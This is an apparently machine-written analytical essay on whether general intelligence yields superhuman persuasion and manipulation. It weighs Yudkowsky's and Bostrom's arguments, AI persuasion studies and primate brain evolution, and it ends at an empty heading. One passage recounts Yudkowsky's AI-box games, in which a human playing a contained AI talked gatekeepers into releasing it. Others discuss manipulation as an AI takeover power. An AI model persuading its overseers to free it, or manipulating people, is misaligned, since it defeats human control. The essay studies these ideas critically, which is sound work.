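# Does greater general intelligence bring superhuman social and manipulative skill?

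## What is being claimed, and how social skill is measured

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI include the claim that a machine far more intelligent than any person would also be far better at charming, persuading and manipulating people. People who accept this claim usually treat social skill as one more thing a powerful mind can do. Skeptics reply that many brilliant people are not persuasive, and that influence also depends on having a reputation, a face or an audience, which intelligence alone does not provide.

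Advances in mathematics have made the dispute concrete. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps are valid. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the proof may mean superintelligence is close, or that the kind of intelligence it took may not carry far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, in which case the same models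 could still "struggle to plan a wedding".

Could a machine that can prove theorems also persuade people better than any person can? The two tasks differ in at least one way that matters for training. A computer can check a proof line by line, so developers can give a model perfectly accurate feedback. Checking an argument in the same way doesn't show whether it will persuade, because a listener may follow a flawless argument and remain unconvinced.

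### Three claims that can come apart

The inference from theorems to persuasion bundles together three claims.

The *cognition claim* is that social skill is a product of cognition. One version is the argument that charisma is a cognitive ability. When a salesperson senses that a customer is embarrassed about money and changes the subject, the salesperson's brain does that work, and in principle a computer could do it too. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual perform well in a range of information-processing tasks, and much of social skill meets that definition. But the claim alone doesn't settle whether greater general intelligence improves social skill, just as knowing that face recognition is information processing doesn't settle whether people with high test scores are better at it.

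The *scaling claim* is that social skill rises with general intelligence. This is an empirical matter, and the slope could turn out to be steep, shallow or flat. The claim can also be made true by definition. *AI Evaluation* cites a description of general intelligence as a trait covering "quickness and quality of response to all cognitive tasks". Anyone who accepts both that description and the cognition claim must also accept the scaling claim, because a mind without social skill no longer counts as fully intelligent. But this follows only from how the word "intelligence" is defined, so we can't infer from it whether a particular machine that can prove theorems also has social skill.

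The *superhuman claim* is that at a high enough level of general intelligence, social skill exceeds that of the best humans. This follows from the scaling claim only if social skill keeps rising with intelligence beyond the range measured in people, and if listeners can be influenced more than the best humans already manage. If there is a limit to how far people can be persuaded, extra intelligence will not help a persuader get past it.

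The superhuman claim could also be true even if the scaling claim is mostly wrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he expects AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025), a paper about a program that researches and argues full rounds of competitive debate, lists the remark in its references. If Altman is right, a fairly narrow system could out-persuade everyone, and evidence of superhuman persuasion would show little about what general intelligence contributes.

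### Two meanings of "superhuman"

A superhuman persuader can mean, modestly, one that does better than the best available humans at the same task or, at the extreme, one that can persuade anyone of anything. If the best human canvasser gets one household in ten to donate, a machine that gets one in eight is superhuman in the modest sense, even though seven in eight households still refuse.

Both meanings are in use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a four-level scale for persuasion. "Low" meant that a model's output was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and "medium" that it was about as persuasive as typical human writing or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. "High" meant the effectiveness of a "country-wide change agent". "Critical", the only level OpenAI described as superhuman, meant the power to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes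 against their natural interest. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, sets a much lower threshold. Linch's tiers run from the median human through the median professional to the human peak, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy, and "genuinely superhuman" means meaningfully better than that peak in several important respects.

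The modest meaning is the useful one because researchers can test it. Winning contests against human experts does little to support the extreme claim.

OpenAI has since dropped its own scale and no longer has a published threshold for superhuman persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet Californian and European law, does list harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and describes it as "strategic distortion of human behavior". The framework sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks it covers, such as cyberattacks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor models after release.

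### General intelligence, in people and in machines

In people, general intelligence has a fairly exact statistical meaning. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single shared factor, *g*, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in a battery of tests. Psychologists usually arrange mental abilities in a hierarchy. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the dominant version, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which has *g* at the top, broad abilities such as memory and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the base.

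Researchers still dispute what *g* is, and the answer matters for the scaling claim. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a regularity in test scores, from psychological *g*, a real capacity in the brain that makes the scores move together. If there is such a capacity, such as faster neural processing, more of it should help with everything that depends on it, perhaps including social skill. If *g* is only a summary of the scores, it doesn't cause any skill to improve, just as a share index reflects share prices but doesn't raise them.

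For AI, general intelligence means the breadth and level of the cognitive tasks that a system can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It splits this into ten equally weighted domains taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and scores systems from 0 to 100%. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

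This scheme puts theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or feels, under reasoning, alongside deduction and planning. Natural speech and fluid conversation come under auditory processing. The scheme does not include winning someone's trust or getting people to do things, so a score of 100% would not show how persuasive a system is.

AI benchmarks show a shared factor too. Krakauer analysed language models as if they were people taking tests, and found that scores on every pair of eight benchmarks correlated positively. On a battery of four, the leading component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when models specialised for reasoning arrived. The later figure rests on only four models. Krakauer notes that the analogy with people is loose because newer models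 are better at everything, models learn from overlapping text, and laboratories optimise for these benchmarks. The four tests cover general knowledge, mathematics and code, so they do not show whether skill at influencing people shares the common factor.

### The parts of social skill

Social skill is the ability to understand other people and get the responses one wants from them. Charisma is the narrower power to attract, inspire and lead others, and it depends partly on what followers see in a person.

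The canvasser notices that the man at the door is holding a toddler and wants to get back inside, which is *reading people*. She replaces her usual speech with a single sentence about children's hospitals, which is *choosing words*. She says it warmly and looks him in the eye, which is *delivery*. Her badge names a charity he has heard of, so she has a start on *being trusted*. She is also standing on his doorstep, which is *reaching people*. Reach is hardly a skill in the everyday sense, but she couldn't use the others without it.

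Research on persuasive AI has identified much the same ingredients. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists features of a system that contribute to its influence. Some involve adapting to the listener's views, mood or personality. Others, such as politeness, mirroring and flattery, build rapport. The list also includes tone of voice, gaze, facial expression and gesture, most of which matter only if the system has an avatar or a robot body.

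General intelligence is obviously relevant to reading people and choosing words, since both are problems of inference and search. It is less directly relevant to the other parts of social skill. A chatbot that only writes has no voice to modulate. Listeners grant or withhold trust, often because of events long before the conversation. A message also has to reach people before it can persuade them, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting someone's attention is the difficult one.

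### Persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues start from influence in general, which includes coercion (a threat that leaves no real choice) and exploitation (taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances). They define persuasion as influence over a belief or action that the target could, at least in theory, resist, and divide it into two kinds. *Rational persuasion* uses relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. *Manipulation* exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Deception, which means instilling false beliefs, is one form of manipulation, but it is also possible to manipulate people without saying anything false, for example by playing on their guilt.

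In practice, rational persuasion and manipulation blend. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites solid evidence on the benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. Simon reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) uses the word for both, because people and AI systems told to change someone's opinion will probably mix rational and manipulative tactics. The broader sense is better for interpreting experiments, because an attitude scale records a change in opinion the same way whether a good argument or a lie caused it.

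The difference matters a lot for the risk argument, though. A machine that could change minds only by presenting true and relevant evidence would have trouble talking people into things that are bad for them. It could still do harm, since someone may reason well from incomplete information and still reach a bad conclusion. But people who worry about a superhuman manipulator mostly fear influence that works whether or not the conclusion is good.

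### How to read a correlation

Studies of people mostly report correlations. Researchers give a group an intelligence test, measure their social skill in another way (a test of reading emotions, ratings by colleagues, or who ends up leading), and compute a correlation coefficient *r*, which ranges from −1 to 1. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for, so an *r* of 0.27 means that one measure accounts for about 7% of the variance in the other (0.27² = 0.073).

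Another way to interpret the correlation is to pick two people at random and bet that the more intelligent one is also the more socially skilled. If *r* = 0, you would win half the time. If *r* = 0.27 and both traits follow a bell curve, you would win about 59% of the time, which is better than chance but makes intelligence a poor guide to any individual's social skill.

A low correlation can also come from an unreliable test. Measurement error shrinks the observed correlation to the underlying one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If an intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9 and a test of social skill only 0.6, an observed *r* of 0.27 corresponds to an underlying correlation of about 0.37, or 13.5% of the variance. A correlation among people also describes only the range of people in the sample, so applying it to a machine far outside that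 range means guessing that the same relationship holds there.

### How to read a persuasive effect

Experiments with AI mostly measure how much people's attitudes shift compared with a control group. In a hypothetical experiment, researchers ask people how much they agree with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assign half to talk with a persuader and half to chat about something unrelated, then ask everyone again.

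| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with the persuader | 42 | 53 | +11 |
| Control group | 42 | 45 | +3 |

The persuasive effect is 11 − 3 = 8 points. The control group's shift is subtracted because the persuader didn't cause it; perhaps people answer differently once they have had time to think. Researchers usually report the effect in "percentage points" (pp) with a margin of error. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), for example, gives a 95% confidence interval with its comparisons. Effects on behaviour are measured in the same unit. If 30% of one group donate and 22% of the other, the effect is also 8 points, but an 8-point shift on an attitude scale is a much weaker result because it doesn't count people who acted.

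Simon compares a shift of about ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talking to the barman, and leaving lukewarm about it but still preferring white wine.

Comparisons between persuaders can be presented misleadingly. If a human expert shifts people's views by 5 points and an AI shifts them by 8, the AI's lead can correctly be reported as either 3 points or 60%. An average also doesn't show how the shift was distributed. An average of 8 points could mean that everyone shifted by 8, or that one person in ten shifted by 80 and the rest didn't move, which would be a very different finding for anyone worried about manipulation.

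## The argument that charisma is a cognitive ability

The argument comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first writers to warn that AI could wipe out humanity. In 2007 he mocked the idea that professional success takes something other than intelligence, as though charisma came from an organ other than the brain. He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, repeat the point in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: "Charisma isn't a substance produced by your kidneys." They grant that nerds don't run the world and that many of the most successful people are charismatic politicians, chief executives and pop stars. But by "intelligence" they mean what separates humans from mice, and in that sense an orator who moves a crowd to tears is highly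 intelligent.

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. The brain produces charisma, just as it produces skill at engineering.
2. Whatever a brain does by processing information, a machine could in principle do too.
3. Intelligence is the whole set of mental abilities that separate humans from mice, so charisma is part of intelligence.
4. AI developers are trying to build machines with far more intelligence, in this sense, than any human has.
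5. Therefore, if they succeed, their machines will be far more charismatic than any human.

### From the brain to general intelligence

The first two premises amount to the cognition claim, and few skeptics dispute them. Charisma clearly depends mostly on the brain, although a tall senator with a famous surname has some advantages that don't come from hers. Yudkowsky and Soares count unconscious processes too, because charismatic people don't necessarily control the behaviour that makes them charismatic.

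But the claim that charisma is cognitive doesn't show that it is linked to any other ability. Progress in mathematics would improve charisma only if the two abilities shared some mechanisms or improved under the same training. The remark about kidneys has no bearing on whether they do.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives evidence that social skill depends on more than general intelligence. Some autistic people have striking difficulties with social cognition but function well in other areas, and people with congenital amusia can't recognise simple tunes although their minds otherwise work normally. Bostrom concludes that normal human talents require specialised neural circuitry as well as general intelligence. If the same is true of machines, an AI could be extremely intelligent in most respects and still lack charm until somebody built or trained the equivalent of that circuitry.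 It may not be true of machines, because evolution shaped the layout of the human brain, and a neural network that learns everything from the same text could be organised quite differently.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Swimming is part of athletic ability. Someone who lifts weights for a year becomes more athletic, but that doesn't mean she can now swim.

The same mistake, which philosophers call equivocation, is easy to make about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" in a broad sense that includes charisma. AI models are quickly becoming more intelligent in the narrow sense that tests measure, but this doesn't imply that they are becoming more charismatic.

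*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this charge against Bostrom. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that an AI might use to take over the world: improving AI, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The essay identifies three senses of "intelligence" in his book and rates how likely two steps of his argument are under each.

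| Sense of "intelligence" | Rapid self-improvement | All six superpowers |
|---|---|---|
| Being able to do most or all of the mental tasks that humans can do | Highly unlikely | Highly likely |
| A single measurable quantity, like IQ | Likely | Highly unlikely |
| Skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end | Unclear | Highly unlikely |

These ratings are one person's judgement, and the last "highly unlikely" looks too strong, since predicting how a listener will react is a large part of manipulation. But the table shows a real problem. Social manipulation is a safe prediction only if intelligence is defined to include it, and a machine built to excel at planning, or at IQ tests, wouldn't necessarily gain social skill too.

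Bostrom puts little trust in test scores. He imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and says we would have no idea what it could do, because it might consist of special-purpose algorithms that solve test questions and do little else.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid equivocating by consistently using "intelligence" in the broad sense. They write that by "artificial intelligence" they mean "the whole package", not "artificial book smarts". On this view, it hardly matters whether people with high test scores are more charismatic, because developers are trying to reproduce the full range of human abilities and won't stop at the ones that tests measure.

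This is a reasonable account of what developers want, since companies have obvious reasons to want models that can sell and teach as well as write code. But they may not get everything they aim for, and a machine that is more capable overall needn't be better at everything. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" allows a few exceptions, and charm could be one.

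The comparison with mice has its own weakness. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and asks whether a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. If a few abilities such as language explain most of the human advantage, more intelligence of other kinds needn't bring a similar gain.

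### Building the missing skills

Bostrom has another argument, which works even if charm and mathematical ability are unrelated. He accepts that an early AI might be good at programming and bad with people, but doesn't expect it to stay that way. He distinguishes a system's *direct reach*, roughly what it can do with the abilities it has, from its *indirect reach*, which includes whatever it could do after first developing the means. Charm would be within the indirect reach of an AI that was good enough at AI research, because it could find that it lacked empathy or political acumen, design a component to supply the missing skill, and add the component to itself.

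He also thinks the image of the nerdy superintelligence comes from a misleading association. When he was writing in 2014, computers calculated well but missed social cues, and the people who were good at working with them tended to be nerds. Neither fact is much evidence of what a mature system that can redesign itself would be like.

The equivocation objection doesn't apply to this argument, which needs only one narrow skill, AI research, to get started. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* raises a different difficulty. If intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, an AI has no single quantity to increase and would have to improve each ability in its own way. A reader commented on the essay that an AI could improve several at once. The reply seems right for social skill, since an AI trying to be charming would only have to improve the abilities that charm depends on.

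However, we can infer very little about timing from indirect reach. Bostrom notes that people today have the same indirect reach as a superintelligence, provided that we eventually build one, but we can't do now what it could do. He also says it is unclear whether an AI could have some of the superpowers without the others for a significant time.

An AI that redesigns itself also needs a way to tell whether the new component works. It has to test charm on people, or on a simulation of people good enough to replace them, because it can't check charm line by line as it can a proof. Testing on people is slow, and they may notice.

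Bostrom thought that a machine would probably need human-level general intelligence before it could have any one of his superpowers. Sam Altman reversed that order in a social media post in October 2023, forecasting that superhuman persuasion would come first. He added that this could "lead to some very strange outcomes", as Lee (2023) reported in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. If Altman is right, persuasion would be more like chess, which computers mastered when they could do almost nothing else.

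The two views are closer than they look, because Bostrom's threshold is much higher. *Superintelligence 8* explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A machine could out-argue the best campaigner alive long before it reached that level. Altman's post gave no reasons, so by itself it is weak evidence. By October 2025, when he was interviewed on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, *Conversations with Tyler*, Altman was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover.

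### Power, authority and trust

If intelligence includes everything that makes people successful, the most powerful people should be the most intelligent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, finds this absurd. After he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, someone asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel realised that, by the same definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Under a narrower definition, such as skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are no longer the most intelligent, since, as Patel writes, "the physicists are not running the world."

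Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you, and much less from clever scheming. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives its president a lot of authority. Having many people like Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, helped Britain build an empire, but Trevithick himself never became powerful and died in poverty. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have given people the wrong intuitions, because their designers isolated and rewarded strategic reasoning. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the normal commercial way, which is very different from a single AI outwitting the world.

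Much of this kind of power depends on having the right credentials. A bank will move a rich woman's money when she gives her password, but will refuse a stranger without it, even one twice as intelligent. Intelligence helps the stranger mainly in finding unintended ways in, as hackers do. It is hard to think of anyone who has quickly gone from nothing to great power this way. A machine far more intelligent than any hacker might manage it, but this becomes harder as people protect more of the world with security measures.

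Patel's examples concern power rather than persuasion. They show that we can't measure someone's social skill by the office they hold, since people do what a president asks partly because of the office. They don't show that charisma is separate from intelligence, because a con artist can be very persuasive with no authority except what he invents. An AI would start without any office and would have to earn trust in some other way.

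Patel accepts that a machine could be good at politics, and says a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he doubts that developers will produce those skills by training models on economically valuable tasks like coding, which is how models are currently getting smarter. He is therefore disputing the scaling claim, not the cognition claim.

### Whether extraordinary persuaders exist

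The superhuman claim also assumes there is room for improvement above the best human persuaders. Some skeptics doubt that any human has extraordinary persuasive talent. Famous politicians mostly rose to power only once or twice, in one country and one period, so perhaps each was the right person at the right time. Hypnosis seems to work mainly on people who want it to. Selling takes some skill, but the skeptics say that beyond a fairly low level, success depends more on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

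The underlying idea is that every activity has a skill ceiling. Two competent players will always draw at noughts and crosses, so a genius has no advantage. The ceiling is much higher in chess, where a few players can beat all other humans and computers can beat those players. Activities with high ceilings tend to have fixed rules, clear results and little luck. Persuasion has no fixed rules and involves a lot of luck, and listeners can resist it.

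The historical evidence for a low ceiling on social skill is thin, because nobody can rerun a politician's career in another country to see how much of their success came from talent. Lyndon Johnson's biographers credit him with exceptional political gifts, but their evidence has the same weakness because it comes from a single career.

A machine could also be more persuasive than the best humans even if no individual human is extraordinary. Suppose that one cult leader is very good at winning over lonely students but hopeless with everyone else, and that one salesman is equally good with retired engineers. A machine that could do both, and could tell which approach a listener needed, would be a better persuader than either, even if it used only techniques that humans have already used. This would be superhuman only in the modest sense, but *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on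 whether existing institutions could withstand superintelligence, treats a modest advantage as dangerous enough. It also suggests that even this advantage may not come soon, because persuading others has long helped people to reproduce and evolution may already have refined the skill.

### The AI-box role-plays

Yudkowsky tried to settle part of this dispute by demonstration. People kept telling him that developers could seal a dangerous AI inside a computer, let it communicate only by text, and refuse to release it. Some couldn't imagine anything that would change their minds, so in 2002 he offered to play the AI himself.

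Under Yudkowsky's rules, the other player, called the gatekeeper, talks to the "AI" in a private text chat for at least two hours and wins a small sum from Yudkowsky by not letting it out. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none and can drop out of character, but has to keep talking. The AI player may lie and may promise anything within the story, but can't offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count. Yudkowsky wrote down most of these rules only after the second game, though he says he followed the ones that applied to him in both games.

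Nathan Russell let Yudkowsky out in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean let him out that July, with $20 at stake. Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger sums. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped playing.

Both players have to keep the conversation secret because, Yudkowsky says, anyone who read it could claim they wouldn't have fallen for it. But secrecy also prevents anyone else from finding out why he won. He may have found an argument that would work on a real guard. Or he may have convinced the gatekeepers that letting him out would make the public take AI risk more seriously, which would be a good reason to lose a game but not to release a dangerous machine. In the first two games, giving in cost the gatekeeper $10 or $20 and put nobody in danger.

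Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His five opponents weren't a random sample, since the early ones had said they couldn't be persuaded and the later ones struck him as mainly curious. Even with a random sample, three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%.

The wins show that a human can sometimes persuade a confident gatekeeper in a game like this, so "I would just say no" is a poor safety plan. But the same man played the AI every time, so we can't conclude from the wins that a more intelligent player would win more often.

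## Whether intelligence evolved for dealing with other people

Some biologists and psychologists think that human intelligence evolved mainly for dealing with other people. If so, charm and mathematics may be two uses of one ability, and a machine that excelled at one would be more likely to excel at the other. Others think that finding food did more to shape the human brain, or that people have special social abilities in addition to their general ones. Much of the evidence concerns brain size, which is only a rough guide to what a brain can do.

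### The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis

In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Humphrey (1976) began with the puzzle that apes solve hard reasoning problems in laboratories, yet he had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full powers of reasoning on a practical problem. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, but they learn how by trial and error or by copying an older animal. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plenty of food and few predators, and did little except eat, sleep and play.

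Humphrey concluded that the difficult problems in an ape's life come from other apes. Each animal gains both from keeping the group together and from outmanoeuvring the others in it, so it has to work out how they will respond to what it does. Humphrey compares this to chess, where every move allows several replies and a good player plans for each of them. Social life is harder than chess in that the evidence is ambiguous and keeps changing, partly because of the player's own actions.

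Humphrey also described how such intelligence could keep growing. An animal's rivals belong to its own breeding population. If outwitting them leads to more offspring, the genes that help will spread, and the next generation will face cleverer rivals. He called this a "ratchet" and thought it would probably stop only when settling social disputes took up too much time.

The idea is called the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, after a 1988 book edited by the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten. Despite the name, Humphrey gave a large role to sympathy as well as scheming. Social animals, unlike chess players, partly adopt each other's goals.

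Humphrey believed that "essentially the same intelligence" later produced philosophy and science. He predicted that a laboratory test of social skill, if anyone could devise one, would also test high-level intelligence, and he suggested that the subject's partner could be a computer-controlled robot. His view is close to the scaling claim, at least for humans and other primates.

### Neocortex ratio and group size

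Humphrey had little except anecdotes to support his argument. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar tested it with measurements in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*. His later paper on the subject, *The Social Brain Hypothesis* (1998), begins with the brain's energy use. An adult human's brain is about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, so it must have brought some large benefit.

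Dunbar concentrated on the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that scientists associate with reasoning. He divided its volume by the volume of the rest of the brain to get the *neocortex ratio*, and plotted average group size against it. He also tested the ecological explanations by comparing the ratio with the share of fruit in the diet, the size of the home range and the difficulty of extracting food. The ratio correlated with group size but not with any of the ecological measures.

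Dunbar admitted that group size is a crude measure of social complexity, but he had other evidence that a large neocortex helps with social manoeuvring. Animals in species with higher neocortex ratios deceive each other more often, even after allowing for how much researchers have studied each species. High rank also gives males in these species less of a mating advantage, as one would expect if low-ranking males were using alliances and female choice to mate despite the dominant males.

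The famous figure of 150 comes from extending the line to humans. Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, fitted this equation to 36 genera of primates, where *N* is the average group size and *CR* is the neocortex ratio:

log *N* = 0.093 + 3.389 × log *CR*

The neocortex ratio accounted for 76% of the variance in group size. A human neocortex has a volume of about 1,006 cubic centimetres and the rest of the brain about 245, a ratio of 4.1. That ratio predicts a group size of about 148, which is known as Dunbar's number and usually rounded to 150.

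The human ratio of 4.1 is about 50% above the next highest among primates, so the prediction depends on the line continuing well beyond the data. Dunbar acknowledged this and gave a 95% confidence interval of 100 to 231. Other measures of brain size produced estimates from 108 to 249. He then looked for human groups of about the predicted size and found them in clans and villages. These groups averaged 148 people in the nine traditional societies with accurate counts. But the same societies also had camps of 30 to 50 people and tribes of 500 to 2,500, and Dunbar picked out the middle level partly because its size matched the prediction.

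Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated the extrapolation with more species and with methods that allow for how closely the species are related. One family of statistical models gave an average human group size of 69 to 109 people, with confidence intervals running from about 4 to 520. Another gave 16 to 42, with intervals from about 2 to 336. Lindenfors and colleagues conclude that intervals this wide make it futile to name any single number.

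People may still have a limit of roughly this size, even if nobody can derive it from data on monkeys. Gonçalves, Perra and Vespignani (2011), in *Modeling Users' Activity on Twitter Networks*, analysed six months of conversations among 1.7 million users and found that a user could maintain at most 100 to 200 stable relationships. But this limit applies to the number of relationships, and a person with few friends could still be extremely persuasive.

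### Fruit against friends

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) challenged the social brain hypothesis more seriously in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. They collected data on more than 140 species, while most earlier studies had used fewer than 50. After they controlled for body size and how closely the species were related, diet predicted brain size, but several measures of sociality did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters.

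Eating fruit may require a better memory and more ingenuity than eating leaves, because fruit is scattered and seasonal and often has a tough skin. But fruit is also richer food, and may simply have provided the energy for a larger brain that was useful for other reasons.

Later analyses have mostly restored some of sociality's importance. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) state their conclusion in their title, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. *Why big brains?*, which compares primates and carnivores, finds that diet is the most consistent predictor in primates, but that two measures of sociality are also linked to whole-brain volume.

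Researchers disagree partly because they measure brain size differently. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 published analyses and found that sociality tended to correlate with absolute brain size and neocortex size, while diet tended to correlate with brain size relative to body size. DeCasien and colleagues had controlled for body size, so on this account they were likely to find an effect of diet. Dunbar is defending his own hypothesis, but the distinction is reasonable because different parts of the brain do different things.

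Even a firm correlation between group size and brain size wouldn't show which caused the other, since large groups may favour bigger brains or bigger brains may make larger groups possible. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, therefore built a model of cause and effect. Each simulated female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain acquires skills, which she uses to get more energy by overcoming four types of challenge. They varied the mixture of challenges to find the one that produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies.

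| Challenge | Who competes with what | Share in the best fit for modern humans |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological | One individual against nature | About 60% |
| Cooperative | Two partners against nature | About 30% |
| Between groups | Two partners against another two | About 10% |
| Between individuals | One individual against another | About 0% |

With this mixture, the model gives an adult brain of 1.28 kg, very close to the real average. Only the ecological challenges make the brain larger. Cooperation makes it smaller, because an individual can rely on her partner's skills instead of developing her own.

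Competition does badly as an explanation for large brains, and the commentary *Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018) explains why. When one competitor becomes more skilled, the others do too, so they all have to support larger brains without getting much more food. By contrast, a nut doesn't get harder to crack when the animal trying to open it becomes cleverer. In some runs of the model, competition between groups did start an arms race in brain size, but it led to endless cycles or to a collapse in which investing in brains was no longer worthwhile.

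These results count against Humphrey's ratchet as the main cause of large human brains, but they don't rule it out. The model covers only competition over energy, whereas Humphrey's primates also compete for mates. It also leaves out culture, and González-Forero and Gardner call their analysis an "illustrative starting point".

A later model, from González-Forero's *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), reproduces the evolutionary growth of the human brain without any direct selection for larger brains. In the model, brain size increased because it was genetically linked to the development of ovarian follicles, given a difficult environment and what looks like accumulating culture. If that is right, large brains may not have evolved for any particular purpose.

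### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

*Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) describes how the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on a large set of tests. Some tests concerned the physical world and others concerned social skills such as learning from a demonstration. In one social test, an experimenter showed how to open a tube with food inside. The children copied the method, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it.

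The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tests and better than both ape species on the social ones, according to the abstract quoted in MindBlog's *Social cognitive skills unique to humans* (2007). If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better on both kinds of test.

Herrmann and colleagues took this as support for the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, which holds that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people. Children use these skills to pick up language, tools and knowledge that no one could invent alone, and then pull ahead of the apes in other areas as well. The hypothesis centres on the social skills needed to learn from others, which differ from those needed to manipulate them.

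The comparison has several weaknesses. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* points out that such studies test apes in cages and children outside them, and that the two groups also differ in preparation and age at testing. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* notes that the chimpanzees in Herrmann's study were about ten years old on average. A toddler who already matches a ten-year-old chimpanzee at physical problems might well have more general intelligence, most of which has yet to develop.

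The tests may also be poor at detecting differences in general ability. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like the apes despite having far smaller brains. If the tests can't distinguish a baboon from a chimpanzee, a tie between chimpanzees and children is weak evidence that their general ability is similar.

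There is also some evidence that social and non-social abilities evolve together. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans in zoos with Bornean ones, which are more solitary in the wild. The Sumatran orangutans were better at solving problems on their own. Forss and colleagues interpret this as support for a version of the cultural intelligence hypothesis in which animals that evolve to learn better from others also become better at learning alone.

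### What each hypothesis would mean for AI

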